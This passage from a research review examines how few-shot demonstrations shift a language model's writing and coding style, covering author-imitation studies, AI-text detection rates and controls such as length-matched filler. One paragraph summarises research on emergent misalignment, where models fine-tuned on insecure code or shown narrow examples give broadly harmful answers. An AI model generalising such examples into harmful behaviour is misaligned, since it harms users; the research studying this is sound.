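Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, changed the names in code demonstrations without changing what the code did. They tested models on contest problems from LeetCode and on missing functions from real software projects in the DevEval benchmark. The table shows the percentage of Python tasks that two of their four models solved on the first attempt.

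| Demonstration | GPT-4o-mini, LeetCode | Qwen2.5 7B, LeetCode | GPT-4o-mini, DevEval | Qwen2.5 7B, DevEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 78.5 | 86.5 | 37.9 | 24.7 |
| Numbered variables (`var0`, `var1`) | 61.9 | 63.0 | 31.7 | 20.3 |
| Numbered variables and functions | 58.3 | 55.5 | 25.6 | 17.7 |
| Common but misleading variable names | 56.1 | 60.5 | 23.3 | 16.1 |
| Short, meaningful variable names | 77.9 | 86.2 | 27.9 | 17.5 |
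| Long, meaningful variable names | 70.4 | 81.2 | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Original names, no indentation | 77.6 | 84.0 | 36.0 | 22.9 |
| No demonstration | 39.8 | 38.4 | 14.9 | 11.4 |

On LeetCode, numbering the variables and functions lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score by about 31 points, while removing the indentation lowered it by less than 3. But the demonstration was a correct solution to the same problem the model had to solve, so the scores measure how well a model can reuse an answer already in its prompt. This is an unusual use of demonstrations. DevEval used more typical demonstrations, with five related pieces of code from the same project.

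Li and colleagues conclude that the meaning of names matters far more than the naming convention. Their evidence about convention is indirect, because no condition kept the words of a name and changed only the convention, for example from `total_price` to `totalPrice`. Misleading names that followed the usual conventions did worse than `var0` and `var1`, which do not follow them, so a conventional form cannot make up for a lack of meaning. The closest test of style alone was the switch to short, meaningful names, which did almost no harm on LeetCode.

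The same switch lowered scores considerably on DevEval, by 10 points for GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between short and long names to how closely each resembled the originals, since project code tends to use longer names than contest code. But all four models also did better on DevEval with numbered variables than with short, meaningful ones, which a preference for meaning cannot explain. The claim about meaningful names is therefore well supported for contest problems but doubtful for code from real projects.

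These scores measure whether the models' code worked, not whether its style matched the demonstrations. A separate test came slightly closer to measuring style. When the demonstrations were solutions to similar LeetCode problems, the models' code resembled them no more than code written without demonstrations did. The similarity measure, CodeBLEU, combines style with content, so it could have missed a small change in style.

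### Narrow examples with broad effects

If a model infers who or what produced its demonstrations, examples from one narrow domain should also affect its answers in others. Training can have a similar effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues (2026), cited by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that narrow examples in a prompt can also change a model's behaviour broadly, without any training. One possible explanation is that the model infers a careless or malicious author from the examples and continues as that author would.

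Li, Dai and their colleagues dispute a similar explanation for the effect of training, that it simply switches the model to another persona. They measured how far each test question was from the harmful training data in the original model's internal representations. The closer a question was, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They reject the persona explanation because this pattern did not appear when prompts made a model adopt an evil persona.

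These results don't establish how demonstrations work, but the same measurement could help find out. If demonstrations work by leading the model to infer an author, they should affect its answers to similar and dissimilar questions about equally, whereas if the model only generalises from similar cases, the effect should weaken as questions become less like the demonstrations.

### Whether style and task have separate effects

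The formula in Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account has a single latent concept, which covers both what a document is about and how its author writes. For example, curt wording in the demonstrations is evidence that the document is a help-desk log, where more curt wording is expected. On this account, it may seem pointless to ask whether the demonstrations' style or their task information changed the model's style.

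Xie and colleagues suggest dividing that concept into semantics and syntax. A model could then combine a familiar kind of content with a familiar kind of form, even if the two never occurred together in its training data. Such a model could infer a task from the demonstrations' content and a style from their wording.

But the distinction between the two effects does not depend on how the model represents them. An experimenter can write two sets of demonstrations with the same inputs, facts and format, one informal and one formal. If the outputs differ in style, the wording caused the difference, even if it did so by changing the kind of document the model inferred.

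In the forum example, suppose the two sets differ only in wording. Each informal demonstration is three times as likely in a forum post as in a report, and the reverse is true of each formal one. As before, the informal set raises the probability of a contraction to 62.5 per cent. The formal set lowers the odds of a forum post to 1 to 243 and the probability of a contraction to 10.3 per cent. The source contrast is therefore about 52 percentage points. This whole difference is an effect of style, and it arises only because the wording changes the kind of document the model infers.

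Separating features in this way also shows which ones a model treats as the task. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one case, every review with one label was positive and ended in an exclamation mark, and every review with the other label was negative and ended in a full stop. They then tested the models on reviews in which the two features pointed to different labels, such as a negative review with an exclamation mark.

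In the sentiment tasks, the models generally followed sentiment rather than features such as length or punctuation. The instruction-tuned model still did so when an instruction or additional examples pointed to punctuation. Across the other features and tasks, the preference was easier to change. Naming the less obvious feature in an instruction raised the share of the instruction-tuned model's answers that followed that feature from 30.5 to 54.7 per cent on average. Si and colleagues studied models from 2022 or earlier, but their method works for any model.

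Rewording a demonstration can also change the task by accident. "Wants refund" and "The customer would be grateful for a refund" report the same request, but the second sounds less insistent, and a model might infer that summaries should convey the customer's mood. The experimenter should check the content of the outputs as well as their style. If both sets of demonstrations produce kettle summaries with the same facts, the rewording probably didn't change the task. If only the summaries prompted by the formal set mention the two unanswered emails, the rewording changed what the model includes in a summary, and the difference in style may partly reflect the extra content.

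## The view that a model's own style largely persists

On the third view, demonstrations move a model's style only partway towards their own. After seeing the staff's three summaries, a model might write "The kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The customer wants a refund." This is much shorter than its zero-shot summary, but it keeps the articles and complete sentences that the staff leave out.

To judge how much few-shot examples change a model's style, a researcher needs to know how the model writes without them and what full imitation would look like. Studies of author imitation can provide both, because the author's real texts are available for comparison.

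### Imitating ordinary writers

Wang and colleagues studied 50 journalists, 150 writers of company emails, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. For each test, GPT-4.1 summarised a real text by one of these people. Six models then each wrote a new text from the summary and five randomly chosen samples of the person's work. Four of the models also wrote a text from the summary alone. The table shows how often, in per cent, a program trained to identify authors placed the right person among its top five candidates.

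| Genre | GPT-4o, no samples | GPT-4o, five samples | Gemini 2.0 Flash, no samples | Gemini 2.0 Flash, five samples | Authors' real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 83.9 | 86.6 | 87.7 | 92.2 | 94.9 |
| Email | 28.6 | 59.7 | 28.9 | 59.6 | 79.8 |
| Reddit | 18.8 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 35.6 | 89.7 |
| Blogs | 17.2 | 39.4 | 19.6 | 44.3 | 95.5 |

The news scores are high throughout, largely because of topic. In the other genres, the samples closed only part of the gap between zero-shot and real texts. For GPT-4o, they closed about 61 per cent of it in email, 28 per cent in blogs and 12 per cent on Reddit.

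A second program tested whether each output had the same author as the real text its summary was based on. With samples, 19 per cent of GPT-4o's blog posts passed, compared with 8 per cent without. For email, 85 per cent passed even without samples, probably because the output and the real email had the same content.

The samples did less to make the outputs pass as human. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, classed at least 99 per cent of the real texts as human. It classed 0.07 per cent of GPT-4o's blog posts as human without samples and 0.47 per cent with them, while the share for GPT-4o's emails rose from 0.1 to 17 per cent. The shares rose much more for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 0.8 to 19 per cent for blog posts and from 2 to 54 per cent for emails. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is better at detecting OpenAI's models, so the gap between the two models may not reflect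 a difference in style.

Only the few-shot prompt includes a request for writing "indistinguishable from the original author's work", so the request may account for some of these gains. It might make a model's prose less like an assistant's whoever the author is. But it doesn't explain the remaining gap, since most of the blog posts failed every one of these tests even with both the samples and the request.

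### More samples, and better-matched ones

Giving the models more samples hardly helped. Wang and colleagues tried 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with each larger set containing the smaller ones, and none of their measures changed much.

The researchers also chose samples that matched the test text in topic or in length, using three models and a subset of the authors. For this comparison, the table adds the percentage of cases in which a text's countable features of vocabulary and grammar were closer to its target author's usual features than to other authors'.

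| Genre and choice of samples | Right author in top five | Closer to the author's features | Classed as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, random | 69.3 | 72.1 | 36.8 |
| Email, same topic | 36.0 | 70.0 | 39.7 |
| Email, similar length | 71.4 | 61.2 | 23.7 |
| Blogs, random | 43.9 | 82.7 | 9.0 |
| Blogs, same topic | 22.1 | 82.7 | 8.6 |
| Blogs, similar length | 43.0 | 68.6 | 27.5 |

Using samples on the same topic instead of random ones roughly halved the attribution scores. Wang and colleagues think a narrow set of samples shows less of an author's range, which makes the author's habits harder to pick up. But the score for countable features barely changed. Perhaps the random samples raised attribution partly by supplying names and subjects that an author often returns to, which the attribution program also uses.

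Matching the length lowered the feature scores in all four genres. It also made Reddit posts and blogs pass as human more often, but emails and news articles less often. No choice of samples was best on every measure.

With random samples, the blog imitations were closer to the right author on the feature score 82.7 per cent of the time, compared with 81.9 per cent for the bloggers' real posts in the main dataset. Yet GPTZero classed 91 per cent of the same imitations as machine-written. Both results can hold because the feature score compares an output only with human authors, so a text can be nearer to its target than to any other blogger and still be far from all of them.

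In *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026), Qwen 3 32B wrote posts for 50 bloggers from neutral summaries of their real posts. LUAR, a model trained to recognise authorship, then scored how similar the results were to each blogger's writing. The outputs scored 0.484 when Qwen had no information about the author, and 0.508 when it had five samples of the author's writing and a request to match the style. Real posts by two unrelated bloggers averaged 0.626, and real posts by the same blogger averaged 0.756. So even with samples, the imitations were on average less similar to the blogger's writing than an unrelated blogger's posts were.

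The samples still had a visible effect. When Sawant used LUAR to compare the outputs with one another, pairs with the same target scored as more similar than pairs with different targets about 92 per cent of the time. Some of this may be due to topic, since each blogger's prompts came from that blogger's own posts. The measured gap between the outputs and human writing may also be somewhat too large, because the outputs were short posts written to order, unlike the real ones. Taken at face value, though, the results suggest that the model adapts its style to each author, but only within a narrow range of its own. A source contrast could then be quite large even if no output would pass for the work of either source.

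### Recent models

Wang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, ran a similar test on six models available in January 2026. They took Amazon product reviews of about 700 words and selected the 100 reviewers whose style varied least from one review to the next. Each prompt contained three reviews by one person and asked for a new one about a different kind of product. A simple version of the prompt asked the model to learn the person's writing style. A more detailed version listed aspects of style, such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and prohibited copying. Each model wrote 400 reviews.

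Gupta and Ishihara also used a version of LUAR, but they reported distances, so lower numbers mean closer imitation. Across the wider collection of reviews, the average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between two by different people. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the person's reviews was below 0.265, the value that best separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs.

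| Model | Distance, simple prompt | Distance, detailed prompt | Successful imitations (per cent) | Sentences copied exactly, simple and detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 | 0.30 | 32.5 | 743 and 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 11 and 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 38 and 2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 2 and 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0 | 13 and 1 |
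| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0 | 34 and 47 |

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded largely by copying. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". Prohibiting Gemini from copying made little difference. The reviewers also repeat themselves, but much less. When Gupta and Ishihara compared three of each reviewer's reviews with that reviewer's other three, they found only 58 identical sentences in total.

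The other five models, by contrast, reused fewer exact sentences than the reviewers did, even when the prompt allowed reuse, and so missed the stock phrases that are part of a person's style. Their reviews were about as far from the target reviewer's as an unrelated person's would be, or further.

The six models also remained distinguishable, although all had imitated the same 100 people. A classifier that used only words and word pairs correctly identified which model had written a review, or that a person had, about 87 per cent of the time. Contractions such as "I've" and "don't" were among its most useful features. Several appear twice in the published list of features, probably because some texts had straight apostrophes and others curly ones, so the classifier may have relied partly on typography. A classifier based on LUAR did equally well.

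Both prompts asked for imitation and included samples, so the study shows the style of the outputs but not how much the samples changed it. The writers of the samples were also unusually consistent, which should have made them easier to imitate than most people.

In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) kept the content of the outputs constant by having GPT-4o rewrite one source text per genre (emails, text messages and tweets) in the style of many authors. Each prompt included samples of the target author's writing. Six authorship verification methods, which forensic linguists use to judge whether a particular person wrote a text, mostly rejected the outputs as the target author's work. Some methods rejected them more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people.

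One reason may be that GPT-4o's rewrites had a more varied vocabulary than the authors' own texts. People tend to repeat words and constructions, and the model repeated them less. But a rewrite can also fail to match its target because it keeps some of the source text's wording, so the differences may not all come from GPT-4o's own style.

### Examples and instructions in code

If a model's default style resists examples, an explicit instruction may work better. Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, compared the two in code. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write a Python program that reads data files, checks that they have the right columns, calculates a few statistics and saves the results. The request was always the same, and only the system prompt varied:

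- No guidance: the system prompt was empty.
- Examples: it contained two very short functions, labelled as good code.
- Instructions: it asked for minimal code, with no defensive coding unless required and no docstrings (descriptions of what a function does) unless the purpose was unclear.
- Both: it contained the instructions and the examples.

Bohr ran each condition 40 times. In a second turn, the model was asked to improve its own program's "readability, maintainability, and error handling". Over both turns, 317 of the 320 programs passed a basic test, so the differences in style didn't keep the code from working.

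| System prompt | Tokens in first program | Functions and classes with docstrings (per cent) | Functions per file | Tokens added in second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2,560 | 99.6 | 3.2 | 266 |
| Examples | 2,036 | 99.5 | 4.4 | 268 |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 37.9 | 2.0 | 175 |
| Both | 759 | 28.0 | 2.2 | 126 |

The examples alone shortened the first program by 20 per cent, the instructions alone by 57 per cent, and the two together by 70 per cent. Neither example function had a docstring, but the model kept documenting almost everything until an instruction mentioned docstrings. It did follow the examples in dividing its program into more functions.

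In the second turn, programs in the examples group grew by as many tokens as those in the control group, while programs in the two groups with instructions grew by fewer. Bohr concludes that examples set a starting point, while instructions continue to restrain the model as the code expands. However, the programs written with instructions were shorter to begin with, so they had less code to elaborate. As a share of their original length, programs grew by 10 per cent with no guidance, 13 per cent with examples, 16 per cent with instructions and 17 per cent with both, so by that measure the instructions didn't restrain growth.

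The comparison also doesn't establish that instructions are generally stronger than examples. "Write the minimum code that works" is an extreme instruction, and a milder one might have had less effect than the two example functions. The examples used the task's own column names and pandas, a library that makes this kind of program shorter, so part of the 20 per cent may come from task information rather than style. Bohr tested one model on one task, with a single pair of examples. No condition used wordy examples or neutral text of the same length to test whether the examples' terseness caused the effect.

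### Examples and descriptions in prose

For prose, the evidence on instructions is mixed. Besides giving Qwen samples, Sawant had it write a detailed profile of each blogger's style and then write from the profile alone. The outputs scored 0.502 on similarity to the author, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.508 with samples. A different language model checked the outputs for five traits of each author, and found 54 per cent of the traits in outputs based on profiles, compared with 43 per cent in those based on samples. But it also found only 43 per cent in the authors' real posts, so the traits were a poor guide to authorship. Sawant suggests that the profiles scored higher on this check because language models had produced both the profiles and the lists of traits, and had picked out the same kinds of features.

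Zeng and Nini likewise found that detailed guidance helped little beyond providing writing samples. In one condition, GPT-4o first wrote its own checklist of an author's habits. In others, the prompt emphasized punctuation, rare words and similar features. None of these approaches did consistently better than a one-sentence request to imitate the samples.

Style descriptions can work better when they don't come from the language model's own reading. In *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, Kim and Jurgens (2026) trained a decoder to turn style vectors, lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's style, into written instructions. An instruction might be to use formal vocabulary or to begin successive sentences with the same words. They trained the decoder on 1.8 million texts that language models had written to known instructions, so it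 could learn which instructions produce which vectors.

Kim and Jurgens then tested Ministral 8B, a small open model, on answers that people had posted on question-and-answer sites. They gave the model either a person's answer with a request to imitate it, or only the decoded instructions. The instructions produced text whose style vector was 26 per cent closer to the person's, and they also did better on two other measures of style. When the language model described a text's style itself, its descriptions matched the original instructions less well than randomly chosen ones did. This may explain why the profiles and checklists in the other two studies achieved so little. A larger model might write better descriptions or make better use of the sample itself.

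The shop could try either method. The instruction "Leave out articles and subjects" is easy to write, and if Bohr's results carry over to summaries, adding it to the three examples would work better than using the examples alone. Describing an individual clerk's voice would be much harder.

### Weak influence or too little evidence

Partial imitation has at least two possible explanations. Demonstrations may influence the model only weakly, so that its default outweighs even a style they show clearly. Or a few samples may not be enough to determine the style. Three summaries don't show whether the shop's staff always write this way or were in a hurry those three times, and a model that allows for both possibilities will stay closer to its default.

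In the Bayesian account, these explanations correspond to a default style with a high prior probability and to samples that each provide little evidence. Either would slow the change, but enough samples should overcome both. The flat results between 2 and 10 samples therefore count against under-specification, but not decisively, since some personas in the experiments on belief dynamics took dozens of examples to appear. Change should also be slow over the first few samples, so the large jump between no samples and five in Wang and colleagues' results doesn't fit this account unless much of it came from the request to imitate.

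Consistent authors were easier to copy, which seems to support under-specification. For five of the six models that Gupta and Ishihara tested, imitations were further from a person's reviews when those reviews differed more from one another, with rank correlations from about 0.37 to 0.66. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because a text's average distance to a scattered set of reviews tends to be greater than to a compact set, even if the text is equally close to the centre of both.

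Bohr's combined condition suggests the same thing. Adding the examples to an empty prompt shortened the code by 20 per cent, while adding them to the instructions shortened it by 32 per cent, perhaps because the instructions made it clear which property of the examples to imitate. But the examples removed fewer tokens when the instructions were present (354 instead of 524), so this is only a hint.

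Further training on an author's work can remove a model's default style almost completely. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), the detector Pangram flagged 97 per cent of prompted imitations as machine-written, but only 3 per cent of texts from models trained on an author's books. Such training also uses far more text than prompting does. In a similar comparison, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used on average 583 times as many tokens for training as for prompting. The difference could therefore come from the extra evidence about the author, from changing the model's weights, or from both.

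The better evidence for weak influence comes from models that respond differently to the same context. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their tuned versions continue the same human-written openings of essays, stories, news articles and other texts. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 9.2 per cent of the base models' continuations as AI-written and 98.5 per cent of the tuned models', although the continuations were of similar length. The openings weren't few-shot examples, and detectors may be better at recognising text from tuned models. But both versions had the same evidence about the writer's style, so a lack of evidence can't explain the difference. The result fits Blevins and colleagues' finding that tuned models converge less than base models on the style of a conversation.

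Kim and Jurgens' results also support the view that examples influence style only weakly. Their decoder brought its output closer to a person's style using the style vector of a single text, so that text must have contained enough information to do this. The language model had the whole text in its prompt but made less use of it.

A model may pick up even less of a writer's style when it isn't asked to match it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a model drafted texts such as apology letters from participants' bullet points, with no instruction to match their style. Drafts for the same participant were not significantly more alike in style than drafts for different participants (p = 0.697). However, bullet points contain little style to imitate, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect.

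Both explanations may be right, for different features of the same text. All three staff summaries leave out articles, so if the kettle summary includes them, weak influence is the more likely reason. Bohr's docstrings are a similar case, although two tiny functions are little evidence of a general habit. The staff's word order is less consistent. Two of their summaries begin with the product and the third begins with "Double charge", so if the model's summary doesn't begin with "Kettle", it hasn't departed from any clear pattern. An experimenter could therefore score the features that all the demonstrations share separately from those that vary.

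## Why a zero-shot comparison is not enough, and which controls help

All three views predict that the shop's demonstrations will change the kettle summary, so a difference between zero-shot and few-shot outputs doesn't favour any of them. It doesn't isolate the effect of style either, because the two prompts differ in seven other ways.

| Property | Zero-shot prompt | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
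| Length | One instruction and one email | The same, plus three emails and three summaries |
| Number of examples | None | Three |
| Task definition | "Summarise" | Also: give the problem and the remedy, and omit the rest |
| Format | Open | Two short sentences with no introduction |
| Topic and vocabulary | A kettle, a lid, a support desk | Also toasters, late couriers, "dead on arrival" |
| Order and position | Nothing to arrange | Three examples in one of six orders, before or after the instruction |
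| Request to imitate | None | Sometimes |
| Style | That of the instruction and the customer | Also that of the staff |

No single comparison removes the first seven differences while keeping the last. Each control below holds some of them fixed, but several introduce new differences.

### Random text of the same length

Demonstrations make a prompt longer whatever they contain. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tried to measure how much of their effect on a model's internal state comes from length alone. Ovcharov tested 12 openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on sorting 204 Ukrainian news texts into seven topics and 196 Ukrainian court decisions into seven outcomes. The few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as the zero-shot ones.

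Ovcharov wanted to test a common explanation for cases in which demonstrations lower accuracy, namely that they push the model's internal state away from the right answer. At the point where the model is about to answer, that state is a long list of numbers, h. The formula for how far demonstrations move it is

shift_FS = 1 − cos(h_ZS, h_FS)

where ZS stands for the zero-shot prompt, FS for the few-shot prompt, and cos for the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. The shift is zero if they point in the same direction. Ovcharov then replaced the demonstrations with random text of the same length, measured the shift again, and called the difference between the two shifts the content delta:

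shift_rand = 1 − cos(h_ZS, h_rand)

Δ_cnt = shift_FS − shift_rand

Dividing shift_rand by shift_FS gives the share of the shift that random text of the same length also produces. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points of accuracy the demonstrations added.

| Model | Shift, demonstrations | Shift, random text | Length share (per cent) | News accuracy | Legal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
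| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 79 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 0.295 | 0.179 | 61 | unusable | unusable |
| Mistral 7B | 0.451 | 0.205 | 45 | +47.5 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.325 | 0.106 | 33 | +37.3 | +9.7 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.327 | 0.103 | 31 | +29.4 | +9.7 |
| Nemotron 8B | 0.277 | 0.064 | 23 | +26.0 | +1.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.219 | 0.047 | 21 | +26.0 | +1.0 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | 0.035 | 0.007 | 20 | unusable | unusable |
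| Qwen3 14B | 0.201 | 0.033 | 16 | +35.0 | −0.5 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 14 | +23.5 | +3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.109 | 0.014 | 13 | +2.5 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.157 | 0.017 | 11 | +14.7 | +1.5 |

The study's abstract gives the length share as 40 to 79 per cent, but in these results it ranges from 11 to 79 per cent. Only three of the 12 models reach 40 per cent, and the median is about 22 per cent.

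Across the ten models with usable answers, the raw shift hardly predicted how much demonstrations helped on the news task (r = 0.20). The content delta, which subtracts the effect of random text, predicted it better (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.043). Both correlations are positive, although Ovcharov describes the result as a reversal. They also appear to be different statistics. The raw shift's rank correlation, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.4, so the subtraction helped less than the two reported coefficients suggest. Ovcharov also reports that excluding Granite, the model with the highest content delta, lowers the content delta's correlation from 0.65 to 0.50, but calculating it from the published figures gives about 0.86.

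Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy on both tasks. To test whether the demonstrations caused this, Ovcharov set to zero the attention from the prompt's last token to every demonstration token, so that the model could not use them directly when choosing a label. Accuracy on the news task rose from 55.9 per cent (114 of 204 texts) to 59.3 per cent (121), compared with 58.3 per cent (119) in the zero-shot condition. A gain of seven texts is weak evidence that the demonstrations did harm, and the two-text difference from zero-shot is far too small to support Ovcharov's suggestion that the longer prompt helped. Information from the demonstrations could also still reach the last token through other tokens. Ovcharov ran this test on only one model, compressed to four bits per weight.

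The study did not measure style, since every valid answer was one of seven labels, but its random-text control would work for style too. The shop would replace its three emails and summaries with random text of the same length. If the kettle summary stayed long and polite, prompt length alone could not explain the curt summary produced with the real examples. A shorter summary would be harder to interpret because, as Ovcharov acknowledges, random text also differs from real demonstrations in vocabulary, grammar and predictability.

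### What to use as filler

The apparent effect of prompt length depends heavily on what fills the prompt. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, had small open models find a four-digit code in a long prompt. When random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence surrounded the code, Qwen2.5 1.5B still found it at least 96 per cent of the time, even in prompts of 32,000 tokens. Liu then hid the same filler from the model's attention but left the other tokens in their original positions. Accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell by 46 points, probably because masking leaves long gaps between positions that did not occur in training. Masking demonstrations, as Ovcharov did, therefore doesn't turn a few-shot prompt back into a zero-shot one.

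The type of filler also mattered for multiple-choice exam questions. In prompts of about 4,000 tokens, the same model scored 57.5 per cent with neutral text, 53.9 per cent with masked text and 36.0 per cent with blank spaces, compared with 59.1 per cent without filler.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) had earlier lengthened prompts with essays, blank spaces and masked text, and concluded that length itself lowers accuracy. They didn't score style, but one of their examples suggests that length can affect it. A model answered a short algebra problem with "x3=146". When they inserted 25,000 spaces into the problem, the model's output was a numbered list of steps, ending with a statement that the answer could not be determined. Few-shot prompts are usually much shorter than this, so the effect on them may be small.

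Every filler has a drawback in a study of style. Readable prose has its own style, so an encyclopedia article might make the kettle summary more formal and a forum thread might make it less formal. Random words have hardly any style, but they are unlike anything in a normal prompt. The shop could try several fillers and check whether the summaries stay much the same. It could also avoid the problem by putting real demonstrations in every prompt.

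### Demonstrations from a second source

Suppose two clerks summarise the same three emails, one curtly and one in full sentences. If one prompt uses the first clerk's summaries as examples and another uses the second clerk's, neither the presence of examples nor their number can explain a difference in style between the model's outputs.

Both clerks should work on the same emails, because topic can influence a style score. In *RT-SFT* (2026), a study of rewriting sentences in a given style, examples relevant to the sentence gave higher style accuracy than random ones in all eight comparisons. But in the author-imitation experiments by Wang, Tripto and colleagues, samples on the same topic lowered the attribution scores, so an experimenter can't assume that a difference in topic always biases the result the same way.

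Even when both clerks summarize the same emails, only one may mention that a customer paid extra for delivery. The experimenter can compare each pair of summaries and edit them so that they contain the same facts. Length is harder to match, because being short is part of the curt style. The difference in length matters little in the complaint prompt, where the emails take up most of the space. With very short inputs, a little filler could make the two prompts equally long.

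If the model's style differs between the two clerks' examples, we still can't tell which clerk's examples moved it away from its default. One clerk might write much as the model already does, or the two might have shifted its style in opposite directions. A zero-shot condition gives a rough baseline, but it brings back all the other differences between prompts with and without demonstrations.

### The same demonstrations in a neutral style

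A neutral rewrite of the staff's own summaries is a closer reference point because it can keep the same emails, facts and order. Researchers often have a language model do the rewriting. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) uses a prompt that specifies neutral sentence structure, word choice and tone, without figurative or emotional language. *AuthorMix* (2026) uses one that specifies "a neutral, encyclopedic tone", which is itself fairly formal.

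A rewrite also picks up the rewriter's habits. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when models from three providers rewrote personal stories, the new versions had fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), fewer first-person pronouns, a more varied vocabulary, longer words and more punctuation. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made these changes about a third smaller but did not reverse them. If the shop has the same model rewrite the demonstrations and summarise the kettle email, its "neutral" demonstrations will probably be close to the model's default style. *AuthorMix* checked for this drift by scoring the neutral paraphrases with the same style measures it used for the final outputs.

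In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a way to cancel out the rewriter's habits. They wanted to measure how much a feature such as sentiment affects the scores from reward models, which rate a language model's responses during training. When they asked GPT-4o to change only a text's sentiment, it nearly always corrected typos too, so comparing the original with the rewrite would mix the effects of sentiment and typos. Instead, they had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to restore the original sentiment, and compared the two rewrites, neither of which had typos. They prove that this gives the right answer on average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the target feature.

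The shop could do the same by having a model turn "Toaster dead on arrival. Wants replacement." into a neutral sentence and then back into a curt one. Both versions would then contain the model's habits. But the first assumption may well fail, because a model is more likely to drop facts when it shortens a text than when it expands one. The restored summary would also only imitate the staff's style, probably weakly, so the experiment could underestimate the effect of the original style.

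### A different task in the same style

The shop might use curt demonstrations from another task, such as its stockroom log, with entries like "Two boxes short. Driver told." If these also make the kettle summary curt, the model can't have become curt by learning what a complaint summary should contain.

Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, also used demonstrations of other tasks, but for a different purpose. They wanted Google's model LaMDA to rewrite a sentence in any way a user might ask, without examples of that request. Their prompt contained seven example rewrites, each with a different aim, such as making a sentence scarier, setting it in France or adding the word "snow". All seven used the same format, with each text in curly brackets. In a test with six unusual requests, the model failed to return a valid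 answer 25.4 per cent of the time without examples and 0.6 per cent with them.

The researchers also had a dialogue version of LaMDA reverse the sentiment of Yelp reviews. It succeeded 59.1 per cent of the time with no examples, 90.6 per cent with the mixed examples and 94.3 per cent with five examples of the task itself. Sentiment is content, not style, but the result illustrates the problem with zero-shot comparisons. The five task examples raised the success rate by 35.2 points over zero-shot, but examples of other tasks in the same format raised it by 31.5.

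Reif and colleagues kept the format constant but not the style. As a control, they used the mixed prompt to ask for a plain paraphrase, and raters found the results noticeably formal and melodramatic. The researchers took this to be a general tendency of their method, but it may come partly from the examples, which are quite melodramatic themselves. In one, a doctor who smiled and gave the patient a lollipop acquires "a malicious gleam in her eye".

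Demonstrations of another task can also hurt performance. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on edited pictures, such as a peacock with three legs, and asked how many legs were visible. The models often gave the animal's usual number of legs instead. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 32B, with 16 demonstrations in every row but the first.

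| Demonstrations | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| Counting legs | 54.4 |
| Counting legs, with blank images of the same size | 28.4 |
| Counting in pictures of flat shapes | 43.5 |
| Naming the colours of animals | 34.6 |
| Naming the colours of flat shapes | 20.2 |
| Naming the shapes of traffic signs | 25.2 |

Most of the other demonstrations lowered accuracy, so a longer prompt and the mere presence of examples don't explain the gain from the leg-counting demonstrations. The drop also means that demonstrations of another task aren't a neutral baseline. With the stockroom log in its prompt, a model might answer the kettle email with a stockroom note. The shop should therefore compare two versions of the log, one curt and one in full sentences, and check that the outputs still summarize the complaint.

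### A full written instruction in every prompt

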